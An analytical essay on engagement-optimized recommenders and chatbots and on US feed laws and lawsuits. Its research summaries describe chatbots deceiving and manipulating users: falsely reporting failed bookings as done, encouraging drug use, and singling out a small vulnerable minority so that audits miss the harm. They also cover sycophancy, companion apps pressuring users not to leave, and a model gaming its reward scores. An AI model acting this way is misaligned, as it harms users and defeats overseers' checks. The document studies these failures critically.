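Even if a company could predict exactly how its system would change someone, it would still have to decide whether to serve the person she is now or the person she would become. Most alignment methods maximize a sum of rewards R(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the AI's action. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the choice explicit by writing the reward as R_θ(s, a), where θ is the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. A designer then has to decide which θ to use before adding up the rewards.

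In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. If the AI judges each moment by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third theory onward. Recommenders that maximize long-run engagement implicitly use this standard. The standard has the same circularity that Galbraith saw in advertising, since the system creates the wants that justify it.

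Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI following this rule would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Initial preferences can also lead people into lives they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it after he wants to stop.

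A more cautious rule is to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. For Bob, that leaves only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They also show that the numbers in Bob's example can describe influence that most people would welcome, such as piano lessons for a child who dislikes the first three and loves the rest.

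Kanwal and Tran would judge how preferences change as well as whether the AI satisfies them. They want changes that people endorse on reflection, that are soundly based on evidence, and that don't come from manipulation. These standards are better than satisfaction alone, but endorsement adds little protection, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion. His conversion fails the other two conditions, but a designer can't check either from his clicks.

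### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot that learns from users' ratings can also influence the evidence it learns from. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to earn good ratings from users played by other language models. They used four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
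- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from making one.
- Other users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
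- When users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view their questions implied, however extreme.

The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved harmfully at first, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too. The third setting most resembles the feedback loop in recommender systems, because the chatbot changes what users do and then benefits from their changed ratings. In the other settings, it mostly exploits weaknesses that users already have.

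The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from information about their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked 100 random conversations would expect to find only about two harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, with disappointing results. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect. The manipulative models often passed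 standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behavior. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would do the same. This is plausible, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' ratings. But the experiments provide little evidence about slow manipulation, because the conversations had only one or two steps. The researchers also tried training on up to ten steps, but this was unstable and did not produce much more harm.

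Newer and more capable models don't all manipulate people to the same degree. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) scored 13 models for manipulation in 1,000 staged conversations. Four models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored clearly higher than the rest, but OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 was not among them. GPT-4o both played the user and scored the conversations, so this evidence is also simulated.

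### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study of 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot the researchers built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

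Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may be zero.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few opportunities. Although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create openings, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because adjusting for who received the arguments only doubles the estimate, to 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose usual conversations offered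 more openings received the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. Treated participants were somewhat more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it, although the two groups had used it about equally.

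This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could gradually change people's politics through hints they barely notice. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and eight weeks of small pushes still had little effect. The open conversation had a far larger effect, but users and outside auditors can see that kind of persuasion. Even a shift of 1 point could matter in a close election, though, and a company could train a chatbot to be more persuasive instead of only giving it instructions.

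The experiment is weaker evidence about drift in what people want to watch or read. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction, so it couldn't learn what worked on each person, unlike the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations. It also could influence people only when the conversation gave it a chance, while a feed chooses every item. X's ranked feed moved the political opinions of people who switched to it more than the covert chatbot did over a similar period, though the two studies measured opinions on different issues.

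A company could test whether a recommender changes users' tastes by randomly assigning some users to one that maximizes long-run engagement and others to a simpler one. After several months, it would offer both groups the same selection. If their choices differed, the recommender would have changed what they wanted, or at least what they clicked.

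## Chatbots trained on user reactions and continued use

Chatbots, like feeds, can log how users react: whether they reply, how long they continue the conversation, whether they ask for a different answer, and whether they press thumbs-up. A company can train a reward model to predict any of these reactions, then favor the replies that score highest.

### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

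Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of messages. If that number was two and the chatbot sent ten replies, the first eight counted as successes and the last two as failures. The labels didn't account for why the user left, so the last two replies counted as failures even if the user stopped only to go to bed.

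Each time a user wrote, the chatbot usually generated four possible replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In Chai's tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer without changing the chatbot itself.

A 30-day experiment compared three reward models with the plain chatbot. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether she would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and the third whether she would do both.

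| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| She accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first model lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. The second barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But this is what one would expect if some replies prolonged a chat without improving it, like the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly reports that people who had very long conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Zo had fewer of them, though this is only a correlation.

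In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined what kinds of replies such signals favor. They had Meta's chatbot BlenderBot generate 20 possible replies at a time and chose among them by predicted user reaction. When they chose the reply most likely to get any response, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked these replies no better than BlenderBot's usual ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering.

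When they instead chose replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, only 8.5% of messages were controversial and 6% unfriendly, and judges preferred these replies to the usual ones. Both methods used people's reactions without asking them anything, so the results depend heavily on which reaction is chosen. However, a chatbot that aims for cheerful responses may steer people away from serious subjects.

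### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from its Llama 3.1. The stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement.

To measure breadth, Meta divides a test into shorter periods and records whether each user engaged in each one. Breadth is the average share of periods in which users engaged. Depth is the average total engagement of those who engaged at all:

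breadth = average of (periods with engagement / all periods), over all users

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

The definition doesn't specify whether total engagement means messages, minutes or something else. Suppose it means messages and the periods are the days of a week. Two users chat on one day and send 10 messages each, while two others chat every day and send 70 each over the week. Breadth is 57% and depth is 40 messages. If the two light users leave, breadth falls to 50% but depth rises to 70, although nobody is chatting more. A gain in depth therefore means little if breadth has fallen.

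Both metrics describe a group's behavior over a week, so Meta couldn't use them directly to train a model on single replies. It used reward models instead. The main one learned from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Others predicted real users' behavior, such as whether they would continue the conversation within 10 minutes or give a thumbs-up.

Meta used these last two predictions only to help select training data. Candidate models wrote several replies to a real user's message, and the highest-scoring reply, if it scored high enough, became a training example for the next version. Nie and colleagues chose not to use predicted user reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, because a model could exploit biases in the predictions. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing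 them good night, so the reward would have encouraged flattery. People also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so the model would have learned to ask fewer of them.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight releases increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. Before releasing a version, Meta checked how often its reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. On messages from real users, version 12's replies scored higher in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. When version 12 went live, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The model had learned to raise its reward scores in ways that didn't make people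 chat more, and it had also started using a lot of emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

The reward model was a proxy for engagement, which is itself a proxy for what people get out of the conversations. Meta measured engagement in a live test and found that the reward model had failed as a proxy, but Nie and colleagues report no comparable test of the second proxy. They describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but do not report whether users became less lonely or were glad they had spent the time. Seven days is also too short to show whether people keep coming back after the novelty fades.

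People may well have chatted more because the characters worked better, so the gains weren't necessarily bad for users. In tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. Needless refusals in response to real users' messages fell from over 20% to under 5%.

### The GPT-4o update

Pressing thumbs-up is more deliberate than sending another message, but training on it can still go wrong, as it did with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT and its roughly 500 million weekly users.

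OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

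OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, discouraged it. The company weighed the few testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

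The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation of the model's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing, and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if the A/B tests looked good.

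OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the problem, because the company made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It does show that an A/B test with real users missed something that a few experienced testers had partly noticed. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, so users don't simply want less warmth.

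### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how sycophancy affects people who ask for personal advice. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models disagreed in 51% of cases on average.

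In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

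A later version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, includes three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

The 13% figure is a stated intention, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back. The live experiment was also lopsided, because it compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one instructed to take the other side. A tactful chatbot that acknowledged merit in both sides might have been as popular as the one that agreed with the user. Still, the study gives a plausible reason why ratings and return visits could reward bad advice, since the person who might have received an apology doesn't rate the answer.

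People may not realize that a chatbot is flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" and "fair." In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral answers and often mistook flattery for ordinary politeness. A minority accepted or even preferred answers they recognized as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

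### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps sell conversation, so their companies have a strong interest in what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six of these apps and say goodbye after a short exchange, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, saying that the companion would be hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

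The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended these replies or whether the models learned them from fiction and role-play. To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes, choose a farewell and receive one of six replies. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.2 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, those averages were 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. Even when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed for an average of 63 seconds.

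The "one more thing" reply made people curious, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me." A reward model that treats any further message as a success would count that message as a success.

Competition might discourage the cruder tactics. In another experiment, people who read the arm-grabbing reply rated their likelihood of abandoning the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The rating for the "one more thing" reply was 43, so the most effective tactic did not detectably increase people's stated likelihood of leaving.

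### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

A user's first impression of a chatbot may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

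After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Companies that train on ratings of single conversations, or decide after a seven-day test, are therefore measuring the appeal of warmth when it is strongest.

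Attachment to the warm versions grew even as their appeal faded. People with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month while their sense of being understood declined. They were also more interested in future AI companionship. The pattern resembles the distinction between "wanting" and "liking" in addiction research. A month with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

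About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people. A larger group, 45%, came to both like and want it more, which sounds like how people respond to an ordinary product they enjoy. Because the study set the schedule of conversations, it measured sadness and intentions rather than how often people would have returned by choice. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

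The results suggest that warmth makes a chatbot more appealing only up to a point. The warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one, which also produced the most attachment. But by the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level.

### What developers say and what they earn

The two companies that have written most about this say they don't want to maximize engagement. In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic's constitution, its 2026 statement of how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the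 friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion.

OpenAI's standard still relies partly on behavior, and two months later its executives set their goal of increasing daily users by 5%. Anthropic's standard is closer to what most people would want, but it is harder to check, because a log of visits doesn't show whether someone came back out of compulsion.

How a company makes money affects which behavior it wants more of. Advertising rewards time in the product, and ads can also become part of the conversation. Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search product was testing ads in the form of suggested follow-up questions, which give the user a reason to keep talking. With a flat monthly subscription, a longer chat uses more computing power without bringing in more revenue. But the company needs subscribers to stay, and attachment to the chatbot can keep them as well as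 good answers can. Anderson and colleagues add that charging by usage rewards continued interaction even when less would be better for the user.

Time spent is a much worse measure of success for personal agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or buying groceries, than for chatbots, because a good agent may need only a minute of the user's attention. Developers of these agents have more reason to want users to connect more accounts and hand over more decisions. Replacing an agent that has learned a user's contacts and habits is also inconvenient, so the user may keep it even if a competitor is better. If the company takes a share of what the agent spends, it gains from purchases the user might not have made without the agent.

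Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out their requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. Because users would choose the mode and could overrule its advice, the proposal avoids much of the paternalism that defenders of choice object to. But such a mode would be hard to train, because outcomes like regret or a repaired friendship may take weeks to appear and companies rarely observe them, while they receive ratings and see return visits every day.

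### When people come back because it helps

One argument for using return visits as a measure is that people go back to a chatbot that has served them well, as they would to a good mechanic. Chai's results give this argument some support. The reward model that steered the chatbot away from rejected replies brought many more people back but barely lengthened their conversations, which suggests that they returned because the replies were better.

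People who rely on chatbots for emotional support also describe real benefits. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots this way at least once a week, following some of them over six months. The participants valued having someone to talk to at any hour without being judged, and help putting their feelings into words. Several had stopped seeing a therapist because they could no longer afford it. If a company had discouraged them from returning to its chatbot, to protect them from dependence, it might have left them without support.

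The same people reported dependence and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots while worrying about both. One wished for a person to talk to instead. Participants' continued use shows that the chatbot was better than their alternatives, which for some were very poor. The study is small, and it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot for support and given up, so it can't show how common either experience is.

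People can return to a chatbot for different reasons. One woman returns because its last answer fixed her spreadsheet, and another because it told her she was right about her sister. Both count equally toward retention. Asking each woman a week later how things turned out would help distinguish the two cases.

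## American feed laws, free speech and jury trials

Companies have mostly been free to choose which user behavior their products optimize for. Several American states now limit that choice when the users are children, and in 2026 juries began holding companies liable for the effects of their choices.

### What counts as an addictive feed

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, or SB 976, became law in September 2024. Its definition of an "addictive feed" doesn't mention compulsion or time spent. A feed counts if it recommends, selects or prioritizes other users' posts using information that the user provided, or other information about her or her device. The federal judge Edward Davila sets out the exceptions in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Among other things, a company can still:

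- show posts by a creator the user has expressly asked to see;
- follow her instructions to block or prioritize particular media;
- offer the next item in a creator's existing series, if it doesn't play automatically;
- deliver private messages.

The law therefore classifies a feed by the information it uses, regardless of what the company is trying to maximize. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's own ratings of tweets would probably count as addictive, while a chronological feed of accounts the user follows would not, even if it kept her up late.

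The law covers any service, not just social networks, that has an addictive feed as a significant part, with exceptions such as shopping and review sites. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the appeals judge Ryan Nelson wondered whether it might apply to ESPN, Chess.com or Airbnb.

In California, a company needs a parent's verifiable consent to show an addictive feed to someone it knows is a minor. Parents must be able to limit their child's daily time on such a feed, and the limit is one hour unless they change it. They must also be able to make an unpersonalized feed the default. From January 1, 2027, companies will have to treat everyone as a minor unless they have "reasonably determined" that the person is an adult. The state's attorney general has to write the rules for determining this.

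New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which became law in June 2024, defines addictive feeds similarly and also requires parental consent to show them to users under 18. Without that consent, it bars notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. In September 2025, the state's attorney general proposed rules for checking ages and obtaining consent, and the restrictions take effect 180 days after the rules are final. California had a similar limit on notifications, but Davila blocked it in 2024.

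### California's stricter rule for under-16s

A second California law, AB 1709, goes further. MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026) describes it as an outright ban on features such as algorithmic recommendations and autoplay for users under 16. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) also lists endless scrolling. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, and LAist (2026) reports that it will start in January 2027.

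AB 1709 began as a ban on accounts for under-16s. The California State Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026) summarizes an April draft that defined an addictive feature as a "psychologically exploitative feature" that a company intends to maximize engagement and that foreseeably leads to compulsive use. This definition is closer than SB 976's to what most people mean by addictive, but it is harder to apply because a court would have to decide what the company intended and whether heavy use was compulsive. Addiction researchers still disagree about when heavy use is compulsive.

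Supporters and opponents disagree about how much the final version of the bill still excludes teenagers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), helped amend the bill and says it preserves young people's access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), urged Newsom to veto it in a letter arguing that it still works as a ban and would cut vulnerable teenagers off from supportive communities.

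The answer depends on whether companies will offer a version without these features. In August, Meta said that SB 976's limits on recommendations would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to minors, according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). But two weeks later, it agreed to settle a lawsuit by making changes that KALW describes as similar to those in AB 1709, which suggests it expects to keep serving teenagers.

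### Whether a feed is speech

The First Amendment restricts how the government can regulate speech, so companies challenging SB 976 first have to show that their feeds express something. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform applying its own standards to posts is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. But the justices said they were not addressing feeds that "respond solely to how users act online," and they returned both cases to the lower courts.

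NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also challenged SB 976. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, ruled against the group on most points. Writing for the court, Nelson described a spectrum from algorithms that promote a platform's own message, which are probably protected speech, to those that give people what they appear to want, which probably aren't. Personalized algorithms might express a message, he wrote, "or they might reflect users' revealed preferences to them." The court couldn't tell where each company's feed fell without knowing how it worked, so the companies had to bring their own cases.

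NetChoice did win its challenge to the like-count provision of California's SB 976, which would have hidden the counts from minors by default. Hiding them restricts what a platform can tell people, so the state had to use the least restrictive way of protecting children. The judges thought it could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, asking Davila to block the rules on personalized feeds while their cases continued. They argued that they use their feeds to tell users something like "we think you will find this interesting." Davila refused on August 5, 2026, calling such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." He wrote that when Meta removes hate speech, it conveys that hate speech is bad. But in his view, a user sees cat videos because Meta decided to show her whatever will interest her and an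 algorithm chose the videos, not because anyone in its boardroom decided that cats are good.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. The companies appealed. On August 21, he refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

### Does predicting engagement involve a value judgment?

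Davila's distinction depends on the claim that content moderation has a "moral valence" and personalization doesn't. He is right about cat videos, since an engagement formula can favor them for one person and chess for another without anyone at the company having a view about either.

But someone still has to decide which behavior matters. Davila describes how Meta combines its predictions into one score, but not how it chooses the weights, and that choice requires judgment. Facebook weighted comments heavily in 2018 because it wanted to encourage conversation. Its later change for posts about politics and health is hard to describe as indifferent to content.

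Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, argues that even a feed that only mirrors what its users want would be expressive, because predicting what someone wants is an opinion, and opinions are speech. This seems too broad. A casino designer also has opinions about what will keep people playing, but few would call a slot machine's payout schedule speech. A formula can reflect a value judgment without communicating it, so Davila could be wrong about the judgment and still be right that the feed isn't expression.

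The mirror comparison is also weak because California would have less reason to restrict feeds if they accurately reflected what teenagers want. Milli and colleagues' audit suggests that feeds don't always reflect what people want, at least for political tweets shown to adults. A ranked feed is better described as reflecting predicted behavior, which lets the state argue consistently that the feed expresses nothing and serves its users badly.

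Nelson wrote that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. A company that tries to correct for teenagers' impulsive behavior by ranking posts according to its own view of what is good for them would therefore have a stronger free-speech claim than one that follows their clicks. Defenders of consumer sovereignty would presumably want the company that follows clicks to have the stronger claim.

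### Teenagers' right to receive speech

Even if a feed isn't the company's speech, the posts in it are other people's speech, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech. The companies made this argument, and EFF and two other groups developed it in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) explains EFF's view that the law keeps young people from using the internet to its full potential by denying them tools that help them find speech.

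Davila had answered that every post remains available because minors can still search for it. Searching works for a teenager who knows what she is looking for, but YouTube hosts about 20 billion videos, and she can't search for a subject or community she has never heard of. Her parents can consent to recommendations, but a teenager looking for support she can't find at home may not want to ask them. The law therefore burdens her access to speech, though much less than removing the posts would.

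The companies' recommendations also cause harm that the companies don't intend. At a hearing in June, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). SB 976 lets companies remove such videos, and it reduces the chance that an algorithm will show one to a child who never looked for it.

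### Suing over the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. People who say social media harmed them therefore sue over features the company built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. They compare the app to a defective product, such as a car with bad brakes, and argue that an app without stopping points can harm a child whatever the videos are about. This claim doesn't treat the company as the publisher of any particular video, so it may fall outside Section 230.

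The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided whether Section 230 protects Meta from these claims. A trial judge had ruled that it didn't protect Meta from some of them, and Meta appealed. On August 10, 2026, the appeals court held that it lacked jurisdiction at that stage because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The ruling allowed about 2,400 suits to proceed, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

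Juries had already decided two other cases. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit by the state, which had accused the company of exposing children to sexual exploitation and misleading the public about safety. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable. Zuckerberg had testified at that trial. The plaintiff said her addiction had damaged her mental health.

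The Los Angeles jury awarded the plaintiff $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta and Google both appealed in July.

School districts have also sued, with mixed results. One in Kentucky sought more than $60 million for a 15-year program to address social media's effects on its students. It settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in May for undisclosed sums, and Fortune (2026) reports that about 1,200 other districts had cases pending. But in November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims from four districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

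### The $18 billion settlement

In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. Meta said it faced theoretical penalties of $1.4 trillion. The trial ended on August 26, in its second week, when Meta settled with nearly every state.

Under the main agreement, Meta would pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas would receive more than $1 billion separately. New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Florida's attorney general said the terms weren't tough enough. The agreement needed a court's approval, and it did not end the suits by individuals and school districts.

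Only $12.19 billion of the main sum is certain. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the rest only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. Meta may be willing to pay more if its competitors face the same limits, because teenagers who use Instagram less could switch to another app, as adults did in the largest deactivation experiment.

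*Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) reports that users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. Meta will also disable like counts, according to *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani). The Ninth Circuit had said that California probably couldn't require this by law, but a company can agree to it.

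### Causation and content

An injured user has to show that the design contributed to her harm, and average effects across users are only limited evidence of that. Suppose that 10 in 100 heavy teenage users become depressed, and that 8 in 100 would have done so without autoplay and infinite scroll. The features then account for 2 of the 10 cases. If we know only that a teenager is a heavy user with depression, there is a 20% chance that she would not have become depressed without them. A jury hears much more about her, including when her symptoms began and what happened when she used the app less, but nobody can observe how she would have fared with a different design.

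States that sue under consumer-protection laws can partly avoid this problem. They can try to prove that a company misled the public, without tracing a particular child's illness to a particular feature.

Critics also doubt that courts can separate design from content. Infinite scroll wouldn't hold anyone's attention if every video were dull, so the harm may come from users' posts, in which case Section 230 would apply. An experiment can separate the two for some features, as the Netflix study did by turning off autoplay while leaving the same shows available. This is much harder for a ranking algorithm because its only function is to choose content.

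Under Davila's ruling, a personalized feed might be protected by neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment. Lawyers had expected a trade-off. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, if a feature gets less protection from Section 230 because it is the platform's own contribution, it should get more from the First Amendment.

California has had to describe feeds in two ways. In the SB 976 case, Davila agreed with the state that personalized feeds are like "dumb pipes" for other people's speech. In Oakland, the state argued that Meta had deliberately designed its products to keep young users hooked. Both can be true, since a company can design a feed badly without expressing anything through it. But the more passive the feed seems, the easier it is for Meta to argue that the posts caused the harm.

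### Companion chatbots

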